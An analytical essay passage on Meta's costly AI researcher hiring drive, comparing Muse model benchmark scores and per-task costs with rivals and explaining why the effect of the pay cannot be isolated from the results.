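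Meta does better in some parts of the market. In October, Muse Wonder Full had the highest score of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the index's tests of office work. Weiss (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" when Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July. Muse Ember, a small model from November, fits that promise. It scores 36, the same as Muse Spark 1.3, and at $0.14 per task it is the cheapest model to score that high. Muse Wonder, however, costs $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 11 points higher.

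### The cost beside the result

The recruits' total pay is secret, but if 50 people earned an average of $20 million to $50 million a year, they cost Meta about $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion over the 14 months of the overhaul. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, and might recover some or all of that by selling the shares. Capital spending over the same months was roughly $135 billion, assuming that the 2025 total and the midpoint of the 2026 forecast were spread evenly over each year. At the assumed pay, the recruits cost about 1% to 2% as much as the buildings and machines, though many of those machines serve Meta's other products.

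For this money, Meta went from a failed model, Llama 4, to one of the leading models and then fell back. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave Llama 4 Maverick 14 points on its index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 35 for Muse Glimmer, a small model whose weights Meta released. But every leading lab improved over the same 16 months, so only part of the gain could be due to what Meta did differently.

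### Why Meta's results can't show what the pay did

Meta changed almost everything at once. It hired new people at very high pay, put Wang in charge, rebuilt its software and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Any of these changes could have produced better models. Llama 4 was also unusually bad for a company whose earlier models had done well, so Meta might have partly recovered without changing anything.

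A fairer estimate would subtract the progress of a similar lab that didn't raise pay so much:

effect = (Meta after − Meta before) − (other lab after − other lab before)

xAI is one candidate, because it also had a great many chips and Elon Musk had criticised Meta's offers. In July 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54. In September the generally available version of Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.6 both scored 61. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between and by then gave Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 53, so Meta's own gain was 8 points, not 10. The gap between the two labs on each date is a safer guide than the raw scores, and it shrank from 3 points to nothing.

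Nobody can credit that small gain to the pay, however. The revised index may explain part of it. The gain also covers only two months, long after the recruits had arrived, and a proper comparison would start before Meta began hiring them. The two labs also differed in their data, managers and release timing, and xAI had raised its researchers' pay somewhat. Even with a longer record, one comparison lab would not be enough, since an unlucky training run at xAI would look like a success for Meta.

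xAI and Moonshot do show that a lab could produce models about as good as Meta's without any reported nine-figure packages for researchers. That doesn't mean Meta could have done the same. After Llama 4, good researchers may have been unwilling to join it for ordinary pay, and without them it might have fallen even further behind.

The case against the pay has the same problem. Muse Wonder's low ranking could be due to poor cooperation between new and old staff, the loss of recruits such as Jiahui Yu, or better work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta could learn more from its own records than outsiders can from rankings. If some teams got expensive recruits several months before others with the same chips and similar projects, Meta could check whether the first teams improved sooner and whether their existing members then left or did less.
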